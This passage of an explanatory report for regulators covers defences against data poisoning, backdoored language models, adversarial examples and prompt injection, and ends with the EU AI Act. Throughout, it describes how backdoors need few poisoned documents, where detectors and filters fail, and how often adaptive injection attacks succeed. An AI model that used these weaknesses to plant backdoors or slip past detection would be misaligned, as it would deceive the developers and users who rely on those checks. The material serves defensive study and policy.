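In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. If those documents were hidden among one billion, a random sample of 4,000, a figure that also appears in China's rules for generative AI, would have about a 0.1% chance of including even one. Inspectors would have to read about 12 million documents to raise that chance to 95%. This would take one person roughly 100 years of full-time work at one minute per document.

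Even this result is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the inspectors recognise every poisoned text they see, which is unlikely if the trigger is an ordinary phrase. Finding one poisoned document would also leave the other 249 in place, though the inspectors would then know what to search for.

If the inspectors find no poison in a sample of 4,000 documents, they can be 95% confident that less than about 0.075% of the whole set is poisoned. In a set of a billion documents, however, that could still mean up to about 750,000 poisoned documents, 3,000 times as many as the backdoor needed.

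Sampling is therefore a good way to measure problems whose seriousness depends on their share of the data, such as how much of it is mislabelled, illegal or in the wrong language. If 1% of documents are bad, a sample of 300 will contain at least one 95% of the time. A regulator could reasonably base a quality standard on sampling, but should not accept a clean sample as evidence that a dataset contains no backdoor.

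Inspectors need to check far fewer documents when they know where to look. Suppose provenance records let them narrow the search to one million documents, such as pages on recently sold domains or edits made just before a snapshot. If all 250 poisoned documents are in that group, checking 12,000 documents gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one that required checking 12 million before.

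An automatic filter can read every document, so its success doesn't depend on which documents happen to be sampled. If it catches a share r of the poison, the attacker has to plant 1/(1 − r) times as much. A filter that caught 90% would force an attacker who needed 250 documents to plant 2,500. Developers can tolerate false alarms because they already discard most of the web text they collect. A false-alarm rate of 1% on a billion documents would remove ten million harmless ones, which they could probably spare. But in the tests of outlier filters, the filters caught almost none of the fluent poison. A filter aimed at one known attack, such as a particular trigger phrase or a service like Poison Fountain, is much more likely to work.

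### Letting many models vote

A developer who can't find all the poisoned data can try to limit its effect. The NSA and its partners recommend ensembles, which combine the answers of several models, because the poison may affect only some of them. An ordinary ensemble doesn't guarantee this, since its models often learn from overlapping data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, showed how to guarantee it for classifiers, which are models that choose one label from a fixed list.

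Their method has three steps:

1. Split the training data into k parts. A hash of each example decides which part it goes into, so an attacker who adds one example cannot move any of the others.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Show a new input to all k models and take the label with the most votes.

Adding one poisoned example changes one part and therefore one model, which changes at most one vote. If 1,000 models classify a road sign, and 700 vote for "stop" and 300 for "speed limit", each vote that switches from "stop" to "speed limit" narrows the gap by two, so the attacker has to switch 200 votes to produce a tie. Fewer than 200 added examples cannot change the result, whatever they contain. In general, the safe number is half the gap between the top two labels, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts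 to removing one example and adding another, and these may fall into different parts. The guarantee in this example therefore covers only about 100 altered examples.

This is one of the few approaches that don't require guessing what poisoned data looks like, but it reduces accuracy because each model is trained on only a small part of the data.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of a single model in the vote | Added or removed examples that at least half of test images withstand | Training time per model |
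|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 images of handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 448 | 0.33 min |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 509 | 0.27 min |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs) | 50 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 9 | 1.49 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 5 | 0.58 min |

Ordinary models get more than 99% accuracy on the digits in MNIST and well over 90% on the photographs in CIFAR-10. The loss of accuracy on digits is small enough to consider. On photographs, a developer would give up more than 20 percentage points of accuracy to withstand nine poisoned images out of 50,000, and splitting the data further reduces both accuracy and the number of poisoned images the model can withstand.

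The main computing burden comes in live use, where every answer requires running 1,200 models instead of one. Based on the times Levine and Feizi report, training the 1,200 digit-recognition models takes about six and a half hours on one graphics processor, and a developer can train them in parallel.

In its present form, the method is unworkable for large language models. The number of poisoned documents it can guarantee protection against is at most half the number of models, so withstanding 250 poisoned documents takes at least 500 models, all in agreement. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 500 models would leave each with about 520 million, far too few to train a good model. Voting on a whole paragraph is also much less straightforward than voting on a label.

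Combining the votes more cleverly may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, this kind of voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data. Improving how models learn from small samples is therefore more promising. Levine and Feizi show how much this can matter in a version of the defence for attackers who can change only the labels. All the models can learn from all the images, and only the labels are divided among them. With 250 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.33%, and the predictions for half the test images withstood 124 changed labels.

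Load-forecasting models are small and quick to train, so a utility could train hundreds of them on separate parts of its data and take the median forecast. But a meter feed that was false for one winter would contribute more than 2,000 hourly bad readings, and a random split would put some in every part. Splitting the data by source would probably make more sense, because one dishonest supplier could then corrupt only one model.

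### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

A buyer without access to the training data can still test the finished model, and such tests have improved in 2026.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. As Matsuoka describes it, the scanner tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. The scanner then looks for recurring strings and ranks them as possible triggers by how they affect the model's output and internal attention patterns.

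That approach works only when the poisoning uses a trigger. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, looked for poisoning that has no trigger and instead makes a fine-tuned model include the attacker's chosen content whenever it performs a certain task, such as writing verse. Their method first picks the three tasks, out of 141, on which the fine-tuned model's predictions differ most from those of its base model. It then collects answers from both models and looks for a phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's. They also tried an existing trigger scanner on 18 models poisoned in this way, and it flagged none of them.

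Two other tests show that the available methods depend on how much access the tester has to the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) searches for traces of a trigger in the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's parameters. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) uses only queries, either repeating the same prompt or feeding the model's answers back to it, to try to reveal a trigger.

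| Test | Poisoned models caught | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, on backdoors with a fixed output | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 clean models | Matsuoka |
| Comparison of answers with the base model | 56 of 108, including 45 of the 53 successful attacks | 1 of 30 clean models | Sun and colleagues |
| Changes in parameters, first version | All | 2 of 6 clean models | *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* |
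| Changes in parameters, corrected version | All | 0 of 6 clean models | *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* |
| Queries alone | 5 of 6, with triggers surfacing in about 1–2% of rounds | At most 0.17% of rounds on clean models | *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* |

The best of these results are good, but the samples are small. Zero false alarms on 13 clean models is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 20%. The researchers also planted the backdoors themselves, mostly in models far smaller than the leading ones. Microsoft's scanner had more trouble with a backdoor that made models write insecure code, because the output varied from case to case. It reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models in that test.

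The two false alarms in the parameter test came from clean models fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The original false-alarm rate of zero came from models that all shared one training recipe. Rescaling the numbers fixed this problem, but a regulator who scans models from many companies will encounter recipes that no researcher has tried.

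Sun and colleagues tested the limits of their own method. When they took the poisoned task off the list of 141, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. When they spread the harmless training data over 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the method with its usual shortlist identified the right task in at most two of 12 models, compared with eight before. Checking all 141 tasks does not solve the problem, because it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. One clean model set off an alarm because it had learned to write "make sure" habitually. The method also needs a clean base model for comparison, so it would miss poison already in the base model.

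Another detector, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), compares a model's internal activity across hundreds of groups of prompts. It ranked the group containing the trigger far above the baseline in all eight backdoored models. But only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, so scanners that rely on a model outputting memorised poison could miss it.

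Even a low false-alarm rate becomes a burden when real backdoors are rare. If a regulator scanned 10,000 models, ten of them poisoned, with the detection and false-alarm rates that Sun and colleagues measured, it would catch about five of the ten and wrongly flag more than 300 clean models. A person would then have to investigate each of those. A scan makes more sense for a hospital that is about to adopt one model and can examine it more closely if the scan flags it.

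### Live and retrieved data

Validation has to continue after training because new data keeps arriving. Signatures protect an assistant's document library if only a few trusted staff can add to it, but they do nothing if the library takes in pages from outside.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) tests a detector that traces which words in the retrieved documents push a model towards its answer. One setting caught more than 90% of poisoned cases for nearly all the models. Stricter settings brought false alarms below 10%, and a compromise between the two still caught more than 80% of poisoned cases. These results are much better than those of filters on training data, perhaps because the detector has to trace only one answer to a handful of documents. But if one question in ten sets off a false alarm, staff will soon ignore the alarms.

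A simpler check measures the perplexity of each retrieved text. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) compares the parts of a text and flags it if the difference is unusual for clean texts. It also notes that this check alone can miss a text whose parts are equally strange, since they will show little difference.

Scanners can also check users' prompts. In *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models that handle both text and images, one gibberish scanner flagged 70% of prompts whose trigger was a look-alike character from another alphabet. All the scanners missed nearly all triggers made by inserting an ordinary word. As with training data, the checks catch strange text but miss normal text with a hidden purpose. Looking inside the model may work better. Matsuoka reports that in controlled tests, simple classifiers trained on a model's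 internal activity could tell with near-perfect accuracy when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger.

Finally, a filter can check the model's answers. Alber and colleagues, who showed that tiny amounts of medical misinformation can corrupt a model, built one that compares a model's medical statements with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and treatments. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) discusses this filter among the safeguards for hospitals. It caught 91.9% of harmful responses, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful responses caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so these figures imply that about one in five alarms was false.

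That is a strong result, and the filter works whether the error came from poisoned data or an ordinary model mistake. But it doesn't clean the training data, and it can't check a claim that the database doesn't cover, such as one about a new drug. A larger share of its alarms would also be false in a hospital where harmful answers were rarer than in the test. Medicine has such databases, but few exist for the advice that an assistant might give in a control room.

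The weather forecast is the load-forecasting model's most exposed live input. The utility can check that the supplier signed it, that the temperatures are plausible for the season and that a second supplier broadly agrees. If it investigates every difference of more than two degrees, an attacker who controls one feed has to keep the false temperatures within two degrees of the other forecast. The damage the attacker can still do depends on how much an error of that size changes the load forecast.

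## How does adversarial training work, and how much protection does it give?

An attacker who controls a weather feed can still shift the temperatures by a degree or two without setting off the utility's checks. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks while it learns, is meant to reduce the harm from such small changes.

On a standard test with small photographs, adversarial training has raised the share of attacked images that a model identifies correctly from zero to about 74%. However, the models usually lose some accuracy on normal images, and the training protects them mostly against the kind of attack the developers used in it. Adversarial training also makes language models harder to attack, but their developers don't rely on it alone.

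### The formula

Most researchers use a formula from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

- x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the correct answer.
- f_θ is the model, and θ is its parameters.
- δ is the attacker's change to the input, ‖δ‖ is the size of that change, and ε is the largest size allowed.
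- L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets further from y.
- E is the average over all pairs of inputs and correct answers, in practice the training data.

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause by changing one example by at most ε. The outer minimum is the search for parameters that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary training.

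The limit ε expresses part of the threat model as a number. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a limit of 8/255. The attacker may then change every colour value in an image by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people can barely see. For the load-forecasting model, a utility might limit the change to two degrees for each hourly temperature.

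If the loss stays small for every allowed change, no allowed attack can succeed. That would be a guarantee, but developers can't try every possible δ, so they use a search to approximate the maximum.

### One training step

The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. A training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training examples and add a small random change to each input.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each input value.
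3. Move every value a little in the direction that raises the loss, and trim any change that exceeds ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually seven to ten times in all.
5. Update θ as in ordinary training, but with the altered inputs and the original correct answers.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are x ← Π(x + α·sign(∇ₓL)), where ∇ₓL is the gradient, α is the size of the move and Π is the trimming operation.

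The developer has to search for attacks again at every training update because the model keeps changing. A fixed set of attacks would soon be out of date, and the model might learn to handle only those.

There is some evidence that the search finds changes close to the worst ones. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few images, and the final losses were all close together. This doesn't rule out a rare, much more harmful change that the search always misses.

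### How much computation it takes

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass through the model, to get its answer, and one backward pass, to get the gradient. Each attack step adds another pair of passes, so an update with K attack steps takes K + 1 pairs. Training with ten attack steps therefore takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the individual operations and found that their method takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training. An attack step takes less computation than an ordinary update because it needs the gradient only for the input, not for the parameters, which roughly halves the work of the backward pass. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, an ordinary update takes three and an attack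 step takes two, so ten attack steps take 20. Their method also needs one extra forward pass on the original image and a final update that takes six units, because it trains on the original and altered images together. The total is 27 units, compared with three for an ordinary update.

Both figures are for the same model and data, but robust models also benefit from being larger and seeing more examples. Bartoldson and colleagues got their best result by adding 300 million artificial images to CIFAR-10 and using more than 10²¹ operations. A factor of ten hardly matters for a forecasting model that trains in minutes, so the burden of compliance would depend heavily on the kind of model.

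Faster variants use a single attack step, which brings the factor down to about two. They score almost as well on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models against AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks. One variant has a robust accuracy of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.0% for the original model by Mądry and colleagues. Another, which reuses computation from the ordinary update, has 41.5%.

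The faster variants are less reliable, however. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one-step methods with ten-step training at four attack sizes. At the smallest, its own one-step method reached 44.8% on CIFAR-10 and ten-step training reached 47.0%. At the largest, on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, an older one-step method fell to 0% while ten-step training kept 4.1%. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. The model learns to resist the one-step attack it trains on but has no resistance to a more thorough attack, so a developer who tested only with the one-step attack would not notice the failure.

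### Results on photographs

The table reports ordinary accuracy alongside robust accuracy because a model that gave every image the same answer would be perfectly stable but useless. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analyses 186 models from RobustBench. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its usual limit is 4/255.

| Model | Test | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
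|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 0% | RobustBench |
| Original adversarial training, developers' own test | CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 45.8% | Mądry and colleagues |
| Original adversarial training, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% | RobustBench |
| Best model, by Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 73.7% | RobustBench |
| Best model | CIFAR-100 | 75.2% | 42.7% | RobustBench |
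| Average of 30 models | ImageNet | 73.1% | 46.7% | Bunzel |

The best model on CIFAR-10 is almost as accurate on normal images as the undefended one in the table, and it classifies nearly three-quarters of attacked images correctly. But getting more than a quarter wrong is a high error rate for one of the easiest tests in the field, and the results are much worse with 100 classes. Progress has also slowed, as the newest CIFAR-10 entries on the leaderboard are from 2024, which may be partly because many researchers have moved on to language models.

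More computing power won't solve the problem with current methods. Bartoldson and colleagues trained over 200 combinations of model and dataset and fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + 0.48

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A and B are constants. Because the exponents are small, halving each of the first two terms would take about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many images, or more than 350 times the computation. The last term, 0.48, would remain even with unlimited resources and perfect artificial images. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

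Human performance was also about 90%, because some attacks change what the picture shows. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best model, and the team judged that 727 of them no longer clearly showed the original object. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The study was very small, but it suggests that part of the gap comes from a fault in the test.

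The rest of the gap may be harder to close. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measured how many independent ways an image can vary while a network still confidently classifies it as, for example, a cat. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one kind of object vary in only about 20. Almost any image is therefore close to one that the network would confidently call a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower numbers, but even the best were far from the human range.

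### Why the true figure may be lower

Salvatore and colleagues point out that a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, since a better attack may exist. On RobustBench, one model's accuracy fell from 75.3% under the standard attacks to 73.1% under a more suitable one, another's from 71.3% to 64.2%, and a third's from 18.5% to 7.4%. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, notes that AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that earlier results were often more than ten percentage points too high.

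Some methods instead provide a mathematical proof that no attack within the limit can push accuracy below a given level. The one such model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, from 2020, has a provable robust accuracy of 32.2%, but its accuracy when not under attack is only 44.7%, which few operators would accept.

### Why ordinary accuracy falls

A very simple load model shows why robustness can reduce accuracy. Suppose that the forecast is wx + b, where x is the temperature and w is the change in load per degree. If an attacker can shift the temperature by up to ε, the worst possible error on a day with true load y is

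|wx + b − y| + ε|w|

The first term is the ordinary error, and the second is the extra error that the attacker can cause. If each degree of cold adds 50 megawatts and the attacker can shift the temperature input by two degrees, the extra error is 100 megawatts. Training can reduce this extra error only by moving w closer to zero, which makes the forecast respond less to temperature. But people use more electric heating in cold weather, so the forecast gets worse on days when nobody has tampered with the data.

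Something similar happens with images. An ordinary classifier uses any pattern that helps it predict the label, including faint ones that an attacker can erase or imitate within the limit. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the early research, reports that adversarially trained models tend to use only features strongly correlated with the correct label. They therefore lose the help that the faint patterns gave on normal images.

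Adversarial training can also fail on small models, because separating two classes with a safety margin around every example takes a more complicated boundary than separating the examples alone. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against strong attacks, some ended up giving the same answer to every input, although ordinary training had made the same networks accurate.

Papers on robust models seldom show how much accuracy was lost, because they don't report what the same network achieves with ordinary training. Bunzel made that comparison for 184 models, using a similar network when there was no result for the exact one. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points. Only two of the 184 robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

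Developers can to some extent choose how much accuracy to give up. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares several training methods on the same small network and CIFAR-100. One has an ordinary accuracy of 60.7% and a robust accuracy of 22.4%, while another has 52.1% and 24.3%. The second is more than eight points less accurate on normal images and about two points more accurate on attacked ones. Combining an ordinary network with a robust one can give a better tradeoff. One such pair on RobustBench has an ordinary accuracy of 95.2% and a robust accuracy of 69.7%, though the operator has to run both networks.

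Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that adversarial training costs g points of ordinary accuracy and gives a robust accuracy of r, while the ordinary model gets every attacked input wrong. If a share p of inputs are attacks, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when

p > g/(g + r)

With the CIFAR-10 averages, g = 7.6 and r = 53.4, so more than 12% of all inputs would have to be attacks for adversarial training to reduce the total number of mistakes. Even for the best adversarially trained model, which scores 5.8 points below the best ordinary one, the threshold is about 7%. Hardly any real system faces that many attacks. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, and an attacker will choose the ones that do the most damage. Adversarial training therefore makes more sense for a face-recognition check at a nuclear plant than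 for a program that sorts a hospital's photo archive.

### Attacks of a different kind

The maximum in the formula covers only changes within the chosen limit, so training does not penalise errors outside it. In the CIFAR-10 tests, attackers may change every pixel slightly. The one-pixel attacks that Morshed and colleagues reviewed change a single pixel by any amount, so a colour value can move by up to 255 steps, about 32 times the usual limit of 8. The stickers that made a classifier misread a stop sign were also large changes to a small part of the image.

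Adversarial training can give some protection against types of attack not used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten digits under attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel, and it also resisted attacks with a limit on the total change. But its accuracy fell sharply when attacks were slightly larger than those used in training. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cites several later studies which found that the protection is mainly against the type of attack used in training.

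Developers can train on several types of attack at once, but each one adds computation and none covers a type that nobody has thought of. *Auto-ART* describes a proposal to keep adapting defences as new attacks appear, much as antivirus companies do. Developers would then repeat adversarial training after release instead of finishing it beforehand. They would also have to judge which attacks to include, since a load model that resists two-degree temperature errors has no particular protection against false meter readings.

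### Language models

Choosing a sensible ε for text is hard because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and an email from a stranger can contain anything. Developers therefore usually drop the mathematical limit and train on a large, varied collection of attacks. They still call this adversarial training, but it lacks even the theoretical guarantee of the original formula.

The most detailed public account is *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions hidden in emails and other outside data. The team wrote a wide range of realistic conversations in which an assistant used tools such as email and held private information. They then used automated attacks to find hidden instructions that worked, and paired each one with a safe response in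 which the assistant did only what the user had asked. They trained the model on these pairs and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses.

Shi and colleagues tested the result against a fixed set of attacks that had worked on the previous model, Gemini 2.0, and against adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model under test. An attack counted as successful if it made the assistant send out the user's private information.

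| Test | Success rate against Gemini 2.0 | Success rate against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of 1,799 prompts | 92% | 18% |
| Average of three adaptive attacks in two scenarios | 89% | 42% |
| Strongest adaptive attack, email scenario | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Strongest adaptive attack, calendar scenario | 100% | 94.6% |

The fixed test alone would have been badly misleading, as Shi and colleagues say. It showed the attack success rate falling by 74 percentage points, while the adaptive attacks showed an average drop of 47. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, yet the average drop was about the same in both scenarios, so the protection did extend to a new tool. It did not extend to the strongest attack, which still worked almost every time in the calendar scenario. The same three types of adaptive attack had also helped to produce the training data,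 and a completely new type might have succeeded more often.

Shi and colleagues saw no noticeable loss in the model's general ability, unlike the results on images. This is probably because a classifier relies on some of the patterns that attackers exploit, whereas an assistant seldom needs to obey instructions in a stranger's email. Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training on ability or security.

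Gemini's case was not unusual. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attackers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A fixed test can check whether an old weakness has returned, but it can't show how a model will do against someone who has studied the defence.

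The leading models have improved since then. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that, in its agent safety tests, Claude Opus 5 improved most over Claude Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against the model in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, this result would still be consistent with attacks working in up to about 2.3% of similar ones. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the same article.

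Attack success rates also vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. A hospital that read only the coding result would greatly underestimate the risk from an agent that clicks through patient records.

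Developers are also hard to compare. VentureBeat reviewed what four companies had published by spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported tests in four settings, OpenAI and Meta in one each, and Google in none for its latest models. The companies also used different attacks. A buyer should look for tests with adaptive attackers, repeated attempts and outside testers. Anthropic's June 2026 safety report, or system card, for Claude Sonnet 5 covers adaptive attacks in coding, computer use and browser use, as well as outside testing and a live programme that pays people for finding weaknesses.

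None of these falling rates shows how much adversarial training contributed, because developers change the model and the safeguards around it at the same time. Anthropic has published results for its browser agent with the model alone, with older safeguards, and with newer ones. More comparisons like that would help regulators judge which measures work.

### Which systems it suits

Adversarial training suits an image classifier when its developer can specify what an attacker might change. A company that makes a traffic-sign reader can change the model's parameters, calculate gradients and collect plenty of images. It can also describe realistic changes, such as dirt, stickers or poor light, that should never cause the model to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

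Setting a limit for a bank's fraud detector is harder. A criminal can choose the amount and time of a payment but can't easily change the age of the account. A single ε for all these inputs would train the model on impossible attacks and leave out some realistic ones. Developers can build such constraints into the training, but doing so takes knowledge of the business as well as of machine learning.

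A rule-based system has nothing to train. If an alarm goes off when pipe pressure exceeds a set value, an engineer worried about false readings can change that value or add a second sensor. Simple statistical models do have parameters, but they may not need an attack search. For the load model wx + b, the worst-case error is the ordinary error plus ε|w|, so a developer can add that term to the loss directly. A duty to carry out "adversarial training" would be meaningless for the alarm and almost trivial to meet for the load model. This is relevant to whether a law should name the method.

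Many hospitals and utilities use a model through an online interface and don't have its parameters, so they can't carry out adversarial training. Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a model with their own examples, but the supplier still decides what customers can change and may replace the underlying model later. Customers can test the system, ask for the supplier's test results and limit what the system is allowed to do.

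### Why it doesn't remove poisoning

Adversarial training deals with changes to live inputs, not to the data a model learned from. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) lists the two as separate sources of unwanted changes in a model's output. The formula treats every y as correct, so if someone has inflated a winter's meter readings in the training data, adversarial training will teach the load model to predict the inflated load, and to keep predicting it even when the weather data is slightly wrong.

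Adversarial training is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor. It tests for harmful changes within a set limit around each training example, but a backdoor's trigger can be a phrase or pattern far outside that limit. If poisoned examples pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen answer, training treats that answer as correct. Data validation and adversarial training therefore can't replace each other.

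### Filters and limits on what a system can do

Operators can also protect the system around the model by filtering inputs or restricting what the system can do with the model's answer.

| Safeguard | Who can apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Whoever trains the model | Attacks unlike those in training |
| Input filter | The supplier or the user | Attacks that look normal, and false alarms |
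| Limits on actions | Whoever builds or runs the system | Less useful systems, and harm within the permitted actions |

Filters are cheap and work with a model that the operator can't change. But like the filters for training data, they tend to miss fluent text. Shi and colleagues tested a filter that flagged unpredictable text, set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

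Shi and colleagues got much better results with a plain warning, placed after the outside data, that told the model not to reveal private information. With this warning, the strongest attack in the calendar scenario succeeded against Gemini 2.0 only 10.8% of the time. Against Gemini 2.5, which had adversarial training, it succeeded 94.6% of the time without the warning and 6.2% with it. This supports using several defences together, but it doesn't show how much the training added, because there is no result for the warning on a version of Gemini 2.5 without that training. The warning also has a drawback, since users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, such as a passport number for a flight booking.

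Limits on an assistant's actions work even if nobody recognises the attack. Hidden instructions can't make an assistant send email if it has no permission to do so. Shi and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with designs that treat the model as an untrusted part of the system. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a similar approach at Microsoft, which separates untrusted text from instructions, tries to detect attacks and limits the damage if one succeeds. The article treats even a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk.

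Limiting a model's permissions doesn't prevent every kind of harm. An assistant that summarises weather bulletins for a utility's control room could still leave out a storm warning, because it must be allowed to write summaries. The utility would have to send official warnings to its staff without passing them through the model.

For the load forecast, the utility could keep a simple backup model that doesn't use the outside weather feed, and require an operator's approval whenever the two forecasts differ by more than 5%. The backup would sometimes be wrong in unusual weather, which would cause some false alarms. An attacker who controlled the feed could still push the forecast up to 5% away from the backup without approval, but the utility would know roughly how much spare capacity it needed to cover that error.

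## What does European law require of AI systems?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples, but it doesn't require adversarial training. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, an ordinary load-forecasting model would not count as high-risk. The main duties were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready.

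### The threats that Article 15 names

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under its fifth paragraph, high-risk systems must be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance. Technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. They must also include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" five kinds of problem:

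- data poisoning
- model poisoning
- adversarial examples, or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting private training data from a model
- flaws in the model itself

The article lists threats and leaves the choice of defence to the provider. It doesn't mention adversarial training, input filters or signed data.

The five verbs apply after an attack as well as before it. Suppose an AI system monitors an electricity grid for anomalies and helps operators decide when to shut down a line. To prevent poisoning, the provider could train the system only on signed meter readings. To detect poisoning, it could compare those readings with the power that substations sent out. It could respond by switching to a backup model, and resolve the problem by removing the false records and retraining. "Control" means limiting the consequences, for example by requiring an operator's approval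 before any shutdown. Adversarial training would be one way to prevent harm from adversarial examples.

The words "where appropriate" make sense for a rule-based alarm, which has no training data to poison, but they also let a provider argue that a useful measure was unnecessary. The plain-language summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* omits these words, so someone who read only the summary would think the duty is stricter than it is.

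The AI Act sets no minimum robust accuracy, but it requires providers to test their systems and disclose the results. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, includes the relevant articles. Under Article 9, providers must test a system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined in advance. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity the provider has tested. Providers therefore choose both the thresholds and the attacks, which is a lot of freedom given how much safer Gemini 2.5 looked against a fixed set of attacks than against adaptive ones.

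Providers can also achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, such as a second, simpler model. If a system keeps learning while in use, providers must guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This rule addresses bias, but an attacker could exploit the same loop.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing and to keep the models secure. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026. Article 55 might cover the language model behind a utility's control-room assistant, but it doesn't cover the assistant itself.

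### What Article 10 adds on data

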